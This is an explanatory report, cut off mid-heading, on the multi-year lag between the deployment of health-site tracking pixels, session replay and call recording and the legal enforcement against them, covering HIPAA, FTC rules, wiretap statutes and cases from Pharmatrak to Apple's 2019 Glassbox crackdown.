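# Why enforcement against tracking pixels, session replay and call recording came years after deployment

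## The three technologies, the laws that apply to them, and how a lag is measured

Businesses use tracking pixels, session replay software and call recording tools to learn what people do on their websites and say on their phone lines. A tracking pixel is code on a website that sends data about what visitors do there to an outside company, usually an advertising platform. Session replay software records a visitor's clicks, scrolling and typing so that someone can play the visit back. Call recording tools save the audio of a phone call, and newer ones transcribe it during the call. Hospitals, pharmacies, health apps and ordinary retailers in the United States installed these tools for routine reasons, such as learning which advertisement brought in a customer or where a form confuses people.

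The same tools can reveal to an advertising company that a particular person has just booked an HIV test. American law has had rules on medical privacy, deceptive business practices and wiretapping for decades, yet most of the cases against these tools date from the 2020s, years after the tools came into wide use. Dates partly establish how long each step took, but it is harder to explain why it took so long. The explanation bears on how quickly oversight of AI products is likely to follow their release. Both questions require some understanding of what each tool sends and to whom, because most of the legal disputes depend on that.

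### What a tracking pixel sends

Tracking pixels are named after an early version, an invisible image one pixel wide and one pixel high. When a browser loaded the image, the tracking company received the visitor's IP address, its own cookies and the address of the page. Current pixels are small programs that collect much more. The best documented, the Meta Pixel from Facebook's owner Meta, runs on about a quarter of all websites. Ghani, Vekaria and Shafiq (2026), in *PixelConfig*, worked out how it operates by deleting individual settings from its code and watching how the traffic to Meta changed.

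Suppose a clinic wants to know whether its Facebook advertisements bring in patients. Someone in its marketing department creates a pixel in Meta's advertising interface, receives an ID number and pastes a few lines of code into the clinic's website. When a patient then opens the page on HIV testing, the following happens:

1. The patient's browser runs the pasted lines and downloads the pixel's main script from Meta. That script is the same for every website. It fetches a second script, which holds the settings for this clinic's pixel.
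2. The browser sends Meta a message reporting a page view. The message contains the full address of the page, which often names a condition or a service, and the address of the page the patient came from.
3. The patient clicks a button, and another message goes to Meta with the text on the button.
4. Every message also carries identifying information. The browser attaches cookies that Facebook set earlier, one of which holds the patient's Facebook user ID in plain text. The pixel adds cookies of its own under the clinic's domain, which still work when a browser blocks outside cookies. Meta also receives the IP address, the browser type and the screen size.
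5. If the clinic has switched on a feature called advanced matching, the pixel picks contact details such as an email address or phone number out of the forms the patient fills in, hashes them and sends them too.
6. Meta matches all this to an account.

Ghani and colleagues found that the website of Equitas Health, a provider focused on LGBTQ+ patients, notified Meta of a registration when a visitor clicked a button labeled "schedule your hiv sti testing appointment now."

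Companies often cite hashing as a safeguard. A hash function turns text into a string of characters that is hard to convert back, but the same text always produces the same string. Meta already has its users' email addresses, so it can hash them and look for matches. A hashed address therefore works about as well as the address itself for finding the account. Kieserman, Andreou and colleagues (2025), in *Tracker Installations Are Not Created Equal*, point out that Meta's instructions to website owners nonetheless describe hashing as a way to protect privacy, a claim that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has twice rejected.

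What a site discloses through a pixel depends partly on how the site configures it. Kieserman and colleagues examined 40,150 websites and found the Meta Pixel on 28.2% of them. Of those sites, 62.3% had set it to collect contact details from forms, but among health sites with the pixel the share was 30.8%. Two clinics with the same pixel may therefore have sent Meta quite different information about their patients, and a study that only counts pixels will miss this.

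### Session replay and call recording

A session replay script first copies the page, including its source code and text. It then logs mouse movements, clicks and keypresses and sends them to the vendor's servers as they occur. The website's staff log in to the vendor's service to watch a reconstruction of the visit, which looks like a video of the visitor's screen.

Session replay scripts send what a visitor types before the visitor presses "submit." *No boundaries*, a Princeton study of these scripts by Acar, Englehardt and Narayanan, shows traffic from one login page to the vendor FullStory in which each successive message contains one more character of the password. Vendors offer automatic redaction, such as a rule that skips any field the page marks as a password. But when a visitor clicks "show password," many pages relabel the field as ordinary text, and the rule no longer applies.

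The important distinction in call recording is who receives the audio and when, though a caller hears no difference. In the older arrangement, a company's own phone system saves the call and a supervisor may listen to it afterwards, so only the caller and the company are involved. With live transcription, the phone system streams the audio to an outside vendor during the call. Speech recognition software on the vendor's servers turns it into text within seconds, and may also suggest answers on the agent's screen or write a summary when the call ends. The vendor may keep the transcript and, if its contract allows, use it to improve its own products.

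### Five laws

HIPAA, the health privacy law that Congress passed in 1996, binds health providers, health insurers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. It does not cover most health apps, because the company behind a period tracker or a fitness app is usually none of these. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA. The Office for Civil Rights (OCR) of the US health department enforces it, and state attorneys general can also bring cases. Before February 18, 2009, OCR could impose at most $100 per violation and $25,000 a year for identical violations, according to eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. Congress then created four penalty tiers based on how culpable the firm was. The HIPAA Journal's *HHS Applies Inflation Increase to Penalties for HIPAA Violations* (2026) gives the original minimums as $100, $1,000, $10,000 and $50,000 per violation. For a firm that did not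 know it was breaking the rules, the range since January 2026 is $145 to $73,011 per violation, with a yearly cap of $2,190,294, as the insurance broker M3 Insurance reports in *Compliance FYI* (2026). The email security company Paubox (2026) notes that OCR still follows a 2019 notice in which it lowered its own maximums, so the published figures somewhat overstate the risk.

The FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices by most businesses, but it generally does not cover nonprofits, which include many hospitals. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's choice, such as when an app promises to keep health data private and then sends it to Facebook. A practice is unfair, even if the company broke no promise, if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.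 Only the FTC can sue under the Act. A first violation usually carries no fine. Instead, the FTC obtains an order to stop the practice, and the company faces civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if it breaks the order.

The Health Breach Notification Rule, which the FTC issued in 2009, covers some health data that HIPAA does not. It requires companies that keep personal health records for consumers, including many health apps, to notify users and the FTC when someone acquires identifiable health information without the user's authorization. On the FTC's reading, a company that sends this data to an advertising platform without permission must report a breach, even if no one hacked it. Individuals cannot sue under the rule either, but the FTC can seek civil penalties for a first offense, so a new offender risks paying more than under the FTC Act alone.

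Private lawsuits depend mostly on the wiretap statutes. The federal Wiretap Act dates from 1968, and Congress extended it to electronic communications in 1986. Its main ban, *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), makes it a crime to intentionally intercept a communication or procure someone else to do so, with a maximum of five years in prison. *Recovery of civil damages authorized* (2010) lets the parties to an intercepted communication sue. A court may award them their actual damages plus the violator's profits, or statutory damages if those are greater. Statutory damages are set by law and require no proof of loss. Here they are $10,000 or $100 for each day of violation, whichever is greater.

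California's counterpart is the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967, or CIPA. It is a criminal statute, but people whom a violation injures can sue for $5,000 per violation or three times their actual damages, whichever is greater, and they need not show any actual damages at all. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), in *SB 690 (Caballero)*, an analysis of a bill to narrow the statute, sets out the provisions that plaintiffs use:

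- Section 631 covers reading or learning the contents of a communication in transit, and also helping someone else to do it.
- Section 632 covers recording a confidential communication, and section 632.7 covers calls on cellular and cordless phones.
- Section 638.51, from 2015, covers pen registers: devices or processes that log addressing information, such as the number someone dials, but not what anyone says.

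At $5,000 per violation, a clinic with 20,000 visitors from California could in theory owe $100 million for one violation per visitor. This pressure from private plaintiffs is ending for pen register claims about websites and apps. Under an amendment that the governor signed on September 30, 2026, only the state's Attorney General may bring those claims (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 690*, 2026).

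### Consent and the party exception

Federal law requires the consent of only one party to a communication, so someone who secretly records her own phone call commits no federal offense. Some states, such as California, require every party's consent. IAB's *Wiretapping Claims* (2024), a litigation guide from the online advertising industry's trade body, lists fourteen such states, including Florida, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Washington.

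A clinic is a party to the exchange with a patient on its website, so under the federal rule its own decision to install a pixel normally supplies the one consent needed. That consent is not enough if the purpose of the interception is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as invasion of privacy). Plaintiffs suing hospitals argue that disclosing patient data in violation of HIPAA is such a purpose. Hospitals reply that their purpose was marketing. HIPAA therefore comes up regularly in private lawsuits, even though patients cannot sue under it.

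In California the clinic's consent is not enough, but courts have held that section 631 covers only eavesdropping by third parties, which excludes the clinic as a party to the conversation. The clinic can still be liable for helping a third party listen, so the dispute is over whether the vendor counts as one. In *Graham v. Noom*, a case about a weight-loss service that used FullStory, the court treated FullStory as an extension of the website because nobody had alleged that it used the recordings for its own purposes. In a case about Facebook's plug-ins on other companies' sites, an appeals court let the claim proceed because Facebook received a duplicate of the communication and used it to enrich its own user profiles. IAB summarizes the defense position by comparing the safe kind of vendor to a tape recorder. Judges disagree about vendors that fall between these cases, and some ask only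 whether the vendor could use the data for itself, regardless of whether it did. The same question arises with live call transcription.

The wording of Section 632, by contrast, covers anyone who records a confidential communication without the consent of all parties, so a company that records its own calls is not exempt for being a party to them.

Plaintiffs under section 631 must also show that the vendor obtained the contents of a communication while it was in transit. In litigation over the Meta Pixel on hospital sites, a federal court counted log-in buttons and page addresses containing words like "colitis" as contents. Other judges have refused to treat keystrokes and mouse clicks that way. Session replay meets the in-transit requirement more easily than a stored chat transcript does, because it captures events live. Defendants can also argue that visitors consented. A pop-up that describes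 the tracking and requires a click is good evidence of consent, while a privacy policy linked at the foot of the page is much weaker evidence. Before the governor signed the 2026 amendment, the law firm Nixon Peabody expected plaintiffs to move to other wiretap claims and these defenses to stay important (*California Legislature passes SB 690*, 2026).

### Six dates and three lags

Six dates can describe the history of any of these practices. The right-hand column below gives them for a hypothetical chain of clinics that puts a pixel on its appointment pages.

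| Date | What fixes it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The tool starts running on the service | March 2016 |
| First public evidence | Someone publishes proof of what the tool sends | September 2021 |
| First official warning | A regulator states publicly that the practice may be unlawful | March 2022 |
| First case | A regulator or a private plaintiff files | June 2022 (patients) |
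| Final remedy | A final order, a judgment or an approved settlement | December 2024 |
| Measured change in practice | A study finds that firms have altered what they do | June 2025 |

The discovery lag, from deployment to the first public evidence, is 66 months here. The response lag, from that evidence to the first case, is 9 months. The resolution lag, from that case to the final remedy, is 30 months. The total is 105 months, or eight years and nine months, and nearly two thirds of it passed before anyone outside could have complained.

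This report records the warning to show whether a regulator spoke before anyone sued. It records measured change separately from the remedy because firms often remove a tool after reading about a competitor's lawsuit, well before any court order, and sometimes keep using it after a settlement. Neither the warning nor the measured change marks the start or end of a lag.

A response lag means little unless we know who filed the case. If the FTC brought its first case against the invented chain in March 2023, the response lag would be 9 months for patients and 18 for the regulator. Resolution lags are even harder to compare. The FTC often files a complaint together with a settlement it has already negotiated, so its investigation falls within the response lag and its resolution lag can be close to zero. In a class action, most of the work happens after filing and counts toward the resolution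 lag.

The deployment date is the least reliable of the six. Companies rarely announce that they have installed a pixel, so researchers look for the code in old copies of web pages in the Internet Archive. Ghani and colleagues tested how complete those copies are. In a sample of 1,000 health sites, they found the Meta Pixel on 72 live sites but in the archived copies of only 43, so the archive missed about 40%. Among 1,000 popular sites, it missed about half. For their history, they also checked only home pages, twice a year. The first archived sighting therefore gives the latest possible deployment date, and a discovery lag measured from it is a minimum. If the earliest archived page with the invented chain's pixel dated from July 2017, the discovery lag would be 50 months instead of 66. The earliest possible deployment date is the day the vendor released the product.

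Session replay is harder to date, because the scripts record only a sample of visitors, which may not include the tester. A live transcription service leaves no trace that a caller could find. Even when the installation date of a Meta pixel is known, the pixel may have started sending some kinds of data later, because it loads its settings from Meta's servers at every visit. A clinic's website could begin sending button text to Meta without anyone at the clinic changing the site.

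Averages over known cases also tend to make enforcement look quicker than it was, because only practices that ended up in court have a response lag. If journalists exposed ten practices in 2020 and plaintiffs had sued over four of them by 2026, after one, two, three and four years, the average response lag would be two and a half years. But the other six would have gone six years without a case, so the median for all ten would be more than six years. Practices that nobody has exposed are not counted at all, and settlements reached after a lawyer's letter, before anyone files, leave no date to measure.

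Calling the delay a lag also assumes that there was something to enforce, which defendants often deny, sometimes successfully. In 2025 federal judge Vince Chhabria ruled for an eating disorder clinic that had used the Meta Pixel, because the undisputed evidence was that Meta had not read the patient's communications while they were in transit. "The language of CIPA is a total mess," he wrote, and he asked the legislature to start again. On pen registers, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found that federal judges in California almost uniformly apply the 2015 provision to websites while state trial judges mostly do not, and it considered both readings reasonable. If a website logged IP addresses from 2016 and was first sued in 2024, the eight years are a delay in enforcement only on the federal judges' reading, and even then the company could hardly have known at the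 time that it was breaking the provision. On the state judges' reading it wasn't breaking that provision, and the eight years are how long it took someone to try the theory.

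## 1998 to 2021: Trackers spread across health websites with little enforcement

### Pharmatrak and the Wiretap Act

Plaintiffs sued a health tracker under the federal Wiretap Act years before Facebook had a pixel. Pharmatrak sold drug makers a service, NETcompare, that let each of them compare its website traffic with its competitors'. Pfizer, Novartis, Pharmacia and others used it from about June 1998 to November 2000. Judge Lynch (2003), writing for the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, explained in *In re Pharmatrak, Inc. Privacy Litigation* that each client pasted five to ten lines of code into its pages. The code made the visitor's browser fetch an invisible image from Pharmatrak's server. The server then set a cookie, a small file with an ID number that the browser sent back on later visits. If someone went to Pfizer's site in June and Pharmacia's in July, Pharmatrak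 could tell that the same computer had visited both.

The drug companies did not want to identify their visitors, and most asked Pharmatrak for assurances that NETcompare collected no personal data. Pharmatrak gave those assurances, and its engineers hadn't designed NETcompare to collect such data. But NETcompare recorded full page addresses, and a rebate form for Detrol, a bladder control drug, put whatever people typed into the address of the next page. Pharmatrak's logs ended up containing some visitors' names, phone numbers, medical conditions and medications. The plaintiffs' expert built profiles of 232 people, 197 of them from the Detrol form.

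Neither side seems to have known any of this when the first plaintiffs sued in August 2000. The trial court ordered Pharmatrak to open its servers in December 2001, and the expert, Matthew Curtin, then wrote the programs that extracted the personal data in about an hour. The evidence came from the lawsuit itself, so there is no response lag to measure. The practice also ended quickly. The drug companies cancelled their contracts shortly after the first suits, and Pharmatrak had to shut down by December 1, 2000, almost three years before the case was over.

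The trial judge ruled for Pharmatrak in August 2002, reasoning that the drug companies had given the necessary consent by buying the service. The First Circuit reversed in May 2003. Lynch reasoned that a company that buys a service does not agree to everything the service does, especially when it bought the service on the condition that no personal data be collected. Website visitors hadn't consented either, since Pharmatrak meant to hide its involvement from them. Pharmatrak eventually won the case after the reversal.

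Pharmatrak also argued, as tracking companies still do, that it had intercepted nothing because the visitor's browser communicated separately with the drug company and with Pharmatrak. Lynch rejected this defense too. NETcompare, much like a modern pixel, automatically copied part of what the visitor sent the drug company and passed it to a third party at the same moment. She thought this would count as interception even on the narrowest reading of the statute.

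But the Act covers only intentional interception, and the First Circuit sent the question of intent back to the trial court, specifying that acquiring the communication must have been the defendant's "conscious objective." The U.S. District Court's *In re Pharmatrak, Inc. Privacy Litigation* (2003) ended the case that November, ruling for the defendants on this point. They had argued that 232 profiles out of roughly 18.7 million visitors, or about 0.0012%, could only be an accident. The plaintiffs answered that Pharmatrak could have installed safeguards and didn't. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Federal District Court Dismisses Class Action Against Pharmatrak* (2003), the judge held that this would show gross negligence at most, which is not enough to establish intent. The resolution lag was 39 months.

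### DoubleClick and the first inquiry into health sites

DoubleClick, unlike Pharmatrak, collected data about visitors on purpose. It was then the largest internet advertising company, with invisible pixels and cookies on a network of more than 11,000 websites. In June 1999 it bought Abacus Direct, which held the names, addresses and shopping habits of about 90% of American households. DoubleClick then removed an assurance from its privacy policy that it would not connect people's browsing with their identities, as Judge Buchwald (2001) recounted in *In re DoubleClick Inc. Privacy Litigation*. The first private lawsuit followed on January 31, 2000.

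The next day researchers at Georgetown University's Health Privacy Project published a review of 21 leading health websites. *Medical Web Sites Faulted on Privacy* (Schwartz, Washington Post, 2000) reported that eight of the sites had business relationships with DoubleClick and three more had similar deals with other firms. Richard Smith, a security consultant who examined the sites' code, found that DoubleClick received the address of each page a visitor viewed. On Drkoop.com, a popular medical site, those addresses contained keywords such as the name of a disease. Some sites also violated their own privacy policies by giving third parties data that could identify visitors. The project's director, Janlori Goldman, said the sites were giving people "a false sense of confidence." Drkoop.com's chief operating officer replied that his company collected data only from people who had agreed to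 it.

The first public evidence that health websites were leaking page addresses to an advertising company dates from February 2000. Regulators reacted within weeks. By February 18, the FTC had contacted HealthCentral and iVillage about their data sharing, according to *WEB PRIVACY I*, California Healthline's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. The privacy group EPIC (2000) had filed a complaint with the FTC about DoubleClick on February 10, asking for a penalty of half of what the company had earned from the practice. CNNMoney (2000) reported that Michigan's attorney general had joined the FTC and New York officials in investigating the company, though the FTC described its own work as "a routine inquiry."

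None of this led to an FTC case. The FTC's *Staff Closing Letters* lists five letters to health sites dated November 17, 2000: HealthCentral, iVillage, WebMD, OnHealth and WellMed. The letter to DoubleClick followed on January 22, 2001. FTC staff concluded that the company had not used personal data in ways its privacy policy didn't disclose, and had not used sensitive data to target advertisements. DoubleClick also had not combined Abacus's names with browsing records from its clients' websites. Its chief executive had put a plan to do so on hold in March 2000, calling it a "mistake".

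That test was narrow because staff were looking for a broken promise, and a company can track people on health sites without breaking one. InternetNews' *FTC Ends DoubleClick Privacy Investigation* reported that DoubleClick agreed to describe its invisible images in its privacy policy. It also reported that the FTC official who signed the letter said closing the case did not necessarily mean the company was innocent. Chief Marketer's *DoubleClick to Pay $450,000 in Privacy Settlement* reported that DoubleClick also paid $450,000 to settle with ten states and promised more disclosure.

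The private suit also failed when Buchwald dismissed it in March 2001. According to Internet Library's summary, she rejected the wiretap claim because DoubleClick's client websites had consented. Two years later, Lynch explained why that ruling did not help Pharmatrak. She wrote that DoubleClick's clients had bought its service specifically to have visitors profiled, while Pharmatrak's clients had insisted that visitors not be profiled.

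Together the two cases left plaintiffs few ways to win under federal law. A website's consent protected the tracking company if the website wanted its visitors profiled, and a tracking company that collected personal data by accident lacked the required intent. Plaintiffs could still invoke the exception for a criminal or tortious purpose, but those in Pharmatrak had not alleged one.

### How Meta's tools developed

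DoubleClick identified most people only by a cookie number, but Facebook had its users' names and could link their accounts with visits to other companies' websites. Ghani and colleagues give the release dates of Facebook's tools for doing this.

| Year | Release | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Beacon | Posted what users did on other websites to their Facebook News Feed. Facebook withdrew it in 2009 over privacy concerns |
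| 2010 | Like button | Sent Facebook the page address and a cookie even if the visitor did not click |
| 2013 | Custom Audience Pixel and Conversion Tracking Pixel | The first let advertisers build an audience from the visitors to a particular page. The second reported five kinds of action, such as a registration |
| 2015 | Facebook Pixel | Combined the two, with nine standard kinds of action and any others the website defined |
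| 2016 | Advanced matching | Used contact details that visitors entered in forms |
| 2017 | Automatic events | Collected button clicks and page metadata without any setup by the website |
| 2018 | First-party cookies | Stored IDs under the website's own domain |

Beacon lasted only two years, perhaps because users could see it publishing their activity to their friends. The later tools sent Facebook much the same information and more, but nothing appeared in anyone's feed unless the visitor clicked a Like button.

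The features Facebook released in 2017 and 2018 matter most for health websites because both were on by default. Ghani and colleagues found that each reached adoption rates of up to 98.4% among the sites they studied that had the pixel. Advanced matching stayed off unless a website turned it on, and its use grew with Facebook's encouragement. The discovery lag for automatically collected button clicks cannot have started before 2017, even if a hospital had installed the pixel earlier.

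### Two surveys of health websites

Researchers meanwhile published evidence that tracking on health pages had become nearly universal. Timothy Libert of the University of Pennsylvania conducted the largest survey, *Privacy Implications of Health Information Seeking on the Web* (2015). Because people usually look up an illness through a search engine, he searched Bing for 1,986 diseases and conditions and collected the top 50 results for each, which gave him 80,142 different pages. In April 2014 his software opened every page in an automated browser, waited 30 seconds and logged each request to an outside domain.

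Libert found that 91% of the health pages sent at least one request to a third party. Google received requests from 78% of the pages, Facebook from 31%, and the data brokers Experian and Acxiom from 5% and 3%. Libert also read a random sample of 500 page addresses and found that 70% named a specific symptom, treatment or disease. Browsers routinely sent the page address along with the request. Even the HIV page of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, sent requests to Facebook, Twitter, Pinterest and Google.

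The 91% figure counts pages that made any outside request, including those that only loaded a shared piece of code from Google and carried no advertising tracker. Libert observed what browsers sent but could not see what the recipients did with it. However, he thought his method would miss some well-hidden trackers, and he regarded the totals as a lower bound.

He was pessimistic about the law. HIPAA did not cover most of these pages. The advertising industry's code required opt-in consent before its members used precise information about cancer or mental health, but allowed them to target people with "headaches." The code carried no serious sanctions. FTC staff had concluded in 2010 that self-regulation was moving too slowly.

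Libert's pages mostly provided information about illness. *Prevalence of web trackers on hospital websites in Illinois* (Robinson, 2018) examined the sites of hospitals, which HIPAA does bind. On February 19, 2018, Robinson visited the websites of all 210 hospitals on the state health department's list, using Ghostery, a browser extension that reports known trackers. He found at least one tracker on 197 of the sites, or 94%. General hospitals averaged 3.5 trackers, and "critical access" hospitals, which are typically rural and have no more than 25 beds, averaged two. Google Analytics was on 74% of the sites, and some form of Facebook tracking was on 26%.

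Robinson's counts are probably too low. Ghostery works from a list of known trackers, and when Libert compared methods on WebMD's page about HIV, Ghostery reported four trackers while his own software detected requests to thirteen outside domains. Robinson also recorded only what was present when he opened each site. He did not test whether trackers followed patients into an appointment form or a patient portal, which later became the main issue in disputes over hospitals and HIPAA. His paper doesn't mention HIPAA. He ends it by asking hospital leaders and policy makers to consider whether such trackers are appropriate.

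Neither survey seems to have prompted an enforcement action, and OCR published no guidance specifically about trackers until December 2022. By comparison, the FTC had contacted health sites within three weeks of the Georgetown review in 2000. One likely reason for the difference is that the Georgetown researchers named companies and compared their conduct with their promises, which is what the FTC needs for a deception case. Libert and Robinson measured how common tracking was. Their results were a good argument for a new rule, but to bring a case, an investigator would still have had to pick a company and find out what it had told people and what data it had sent.

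### Suing Facebook, then suing the hospital

In 2016, about six years after Facebook's Like button became available, three Facebook users sued the company and several health organizations over tracking on sites including those of the American Cancer Society, the Melanoma Research Foundation and the MD Anderson Cancer Center. MediaPost's *Court Sides With Facebook Over Tracking At Health Sites* reported that the users alleged Facebook had collected data about their visits through the button and used it to sell targeted advertising.

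Judge Edward Davila dismissed the case on May 9, 2017, before the plaintiffs could examine Facebook's records. He also ruled that he had no jurisdiction over the American Cancer Society and the other site operators, because they were not based in California (MediaPost's *Facebook Prevails In Privacy Suit Over Tracking On Health Sites*). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, affirmed on December 6, 2018.

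Both courts found that the users had consented. In *Smith v. Facebook, Inc.*, the Ninth Circuit considered whether the circumstances as a whole showed that a reasonable person would have understood what they were agreeing to. Everyone who opens a Facebook account accepts its terms and policies, which disclosed that Facebook collected data about its users on other websites and used it for advertising. The judges thought a reasonable person would understand that this could include visits to any site with a Like button.

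The plaintiffs replied that several of the health sites had promised not to share visitors' data, so a reader of those promises would not expect Facebook to receive it. The court held that Facebook was not bound by what other websites had promised. EPIC (2018), which had filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs, objected that the disclosure was buried deep in Facebook's policy and that "consent is not an acid rinse that dissolves common sense." This objection seems harder for Facebook to answer. A visitor may have read on a cancer charity's website that her visit was private, and it's odd to say that the vaguer terms she accepted from Facebook years earlier settle what she understood.

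The plaintiffs also replied that health information should require stricter consent, as it does under HIPAA. The judges answered that the data showed only that the plaintiffs had "searched and viewed publicly available health information." Someone who reads about melanoma may be a patient, a worried relative or a student. That distinction is reasonable for a general article but less convincing for a hospital's site, where people also look for a doctor or book an appointment, and where the page address can show what they came to do.

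Quarles' *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Complaint Against Facebook*, a law firm newsletter, noted that the opinion was unpublished, so it did not bind other judges. The ruling was still discouraging, because Facebook had an agreement with every user and the Ninth Circuit had now accepted that agreement as consent to tracking on cancer websites. In Pharmatrak, the visitors had no relationship with the tracking company and so could not have agreed to anything.

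In 2019, patients in Massachusetts sued the hospital group now called Mass General Brigham, then Partners HealthCare, in state court over cookies, pixels and analytics tools on its public websites. Because the defendant was local, jurisdiction was not an obstacle. The plaintiffs were challenging the hospitals' own conduct, and a patient's acceptance of Facebook's terms of service is weak evidence that she agreed to let a hospital share her data. Massachusetts also requires every party to a communication to consent to its interception, so a hospital could not rely on its own consent the way DoubleClick's clients had.

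Mass General Brigham settled for about $18 million, about 40 times what DoubleClick had paid ten states. Because the case settled, no court made a final ruling on whether the trackers were illegal, and other hospitals could still argue that they were not. But every hospital with similar tools on its website could now see what a claim might cost, and lawyers could see which defendant to sue.

### The Health Breach Notification Rule

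The FTC issued the Health Breach Notification Rule on instructions from Congress but brought no cases under it for the next twelve years. The agency acknowledged this in its *Statement of the Commission on Breaches by Health Apps* (September 15, 2021) and added that many companies appeared to misunderstand the rule's requirements.

Companies had some excuse for not applying the Health Breach Notification Rule to data they shared with advertisers, because its name suggests hacking. Informed outsiders read it that way too. Libert, who had reviewed the law to see what protected people on health websites, described the rule as a duty to tell users when someone had stolen their records. The FTC had brought no enforcement action to correct this impression. Even its January 2021 case against Flo, a period-tracking app, relied on the ban on deceptive practices and not on the rule. The rule also depends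 on companies to report themselves, and a company that doesn't think sharing data with an advertiser is a breach won't report it.

The 2021 statement set out a much broader reading, in three steps:

1. The rule covers personal health records with information that a health care provider created or received. The developer of a health app counts as a provider, because it "furnishes health care services or supplies."
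2. A personal health record must be able to draw information from multiple sources. An app qualifies if it has the technical capacity to do so, for instance by taking what the user types and also syncing with a fitness tracker. Only one of the sources needs to supply health information. A blood sugar app that also reads dates from the phone's calendar is covered.
3. A breach includes any sharing of this information without the user's authorization, whether or not anyone broke into a system.

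This reading brought a large share of health apps under the rule. The FTC said it intended to bring cases, with penalties of up to $43,792 per violation per day.

The commissioners approved the statement by three votes to two. The dissenters, Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson, argued that the majority was reading the rule more broadly than its text and the FTC's earlier guidance to businesses supported, though they did not dispute that health apps handle sensitive data. The FTC had opened a formal review of the rule in 2020 and asked for public comments on how it should apply to apps. The dissenters objected that the majority was answering that question before finishing the review, and they thought the agency should write a wider rule if it wanted one.

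This objection is stronger against some steps than others. The third step matters most for tracking pixels, and the majority has a good case for it. The rule defines a breach of security as the acquisition of health information "without the authorization of the individual." That definition doesn't mention hacking, and an advertising company that receives a user's data without her permission has acquired it in the ordinary sense. The first step is much harder to defend. Few people would call the maker of a step counter or a diet diary a health care provider, and if furnishing "health care services or supplies" is enough, it is hard to see where the category ends. The second step is somewhere in between, since an app could fall under the rule because of a calendar connection unrelated to health.

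The dissenters' objection to the procedure has some force even if one accepts the majority's reading. A company that had followed the FTC's earlier guidance could learn in September 2021 that it might have been violating the rule for years, with a penalty of tens of thousands of dollars a day. But the statement gave companies public notice before the first penalty, and the review that the dissenters wanted to wait for had already been open for more than a year. The FTC first enforced the rule in February 2023, against GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs.

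## 2017 to 2025: Session replay is exposed and private lawsuits follow

Libert and Robinson counted trackers on health websites, but neither could show what a particular company had received about a particular patient. On November 15, 2017, Acar and colleagues published that kind of evidence in a Princeton study of session replay, which named vendors and websites. Its screenshots showed a prescription and a credit card number being sent to an outside company.

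### What the Princeton study found

A replay script can be present on a page without recording, so Acar and colleagues tested whether scripts were recording. Their software visited the home page and five other pages on each of the 50,000 most popular websites. It inserted a unique string of characters into every page and searched the outgoing traffic for that string, including encoded and hashed versions. If an outside company received a lot of data from a site but the string didn't turn up, the researchers returned to the site and inserted 200 kilobytes of filler. If the outgoing data then grew by roughly the compressed size of the filler, the script was copying the whole page.

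They found scripts from seven vendors recording on 482 of the sites, or about 1%. The true number was probably higher, because scripts often record only a sample of visits. Acar and colleagues later extended the count to the top million sites and at least 14 vendors. They found the vendors' code on 99,174 of those sites and evidence of recording on 7,918.

For patients, the most serious leak was at the pharmacy chain Walgreens, which used FullStory on its prescription pages. Walgreens had tried to prevent it with redaction rules, which hid the patient's name, the doctor's name and the quantity in a test request for Zoloft, an antidepressant. But the rules did not hide the drug, and an earlier page had already sent FullStory the patient's full name, so anyone with access to the recording could link the patient to the drug. FullStory also received the medical conditions that Walgreens customers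 selected in their health history, although its terms prohibited clients from sending it health information.

This could happen without anyone at Walgreens being careless, because the vendors' automatic redaction covered some form fields but apparently not the text displayed on a page. A website's staff had to find and label every sensitive item by hand, and check again whenever the page changed.

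Other sites made less effort to redact data and leaked more of it. The clothing store Bonobos sent FullStory each customer's full card number, expiration date and security code. The vendor SessionCam received passwords from a registration form on one site. Gradescope, a service for grading coursework, sent students' names, grades and instructors' comments to FullStory. The affected courses included Princeton's own information security course.

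Gradescope removed FullStory within a few hours of hearing from the researchers, according to a post at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Walgreens and Bonobos also removed it. Acar and colleagues recorded that FullStory fixed a password leak and that two other vendors, Yandex and Smartlook, limited their collection. Chrome and Safari made no change to stop scripts from copying whole pages, so other websites that installed such scripts could still make the same mistakes as Walgreens.

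The researchers also presented their findings at an FTC event. One finding concerned Walgreens, which asked new customers questions to verify their identity and told them on the page that it "cannot access or view your answers." FullStory received the answer options, and its record of mouse movements would probably have shown which one the customer picked. The mismatch between Walgreens' promise and its conduct looks like a reasonable start for a deception case. However, private plaintiffs brought the lawsuits that tested session replay under wiretap law.

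### Apple responds in a day

Phone apps can also contain session replay software. On February 6, 2019, the news site TechCrunch reported that several popular iPhone apps used Glassbox's software to record what users did on their screens. MacRumors' *Apple Forces Developers to Remove Screen Recording Code From iOS Apps* (2019) listed Air Canada, Expedia, Hotels.com and Singapore Airlines among these apps and said that none of those it listed disclosed the recording in their privacy policies.

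Apple told developers the next day to disclose the recording or remove it. Its rules already required apps to get explicit consent and show a visible sign while recording. Apple gave at least one developer less than a day to remove the code and resubmit the app, or it would pull the app from the App Store. Glassbox answered that neither it nor its customers wanted to spy on anyone, and that customers could mask all personal data. It also said customers should tell people about the recording, as call centers do.

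Apple's one-day response was probably the fastest in the history of these tools. The FTC's contact with health sites in 2000, which was also quick, took more than two weeks. The apps had broken Apple's written rule, and Apple controlled the only store through which they reached most iPhone users, so it did not have to show that the recording had injured anyone or counted as interception.

It is less clear how much recording stopped. Reisinger (2019), in *Apple Reportedly Threatens to Take Down Apps that Secretly Record Users’ Activity*, reported that nobody knew whether the apps had complied. Expedia Group, which also spoke for Hotels.com, said it wasn't actively using Glassbox in any of its apps and that some Android versions still contained disabled code from an earlier trial. Apple's order did not affect Android phones or websites. Apple had also let these apps into its store despite its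 own rule, and it acted only after journalists found the recording.

### The first wave of lawsuits

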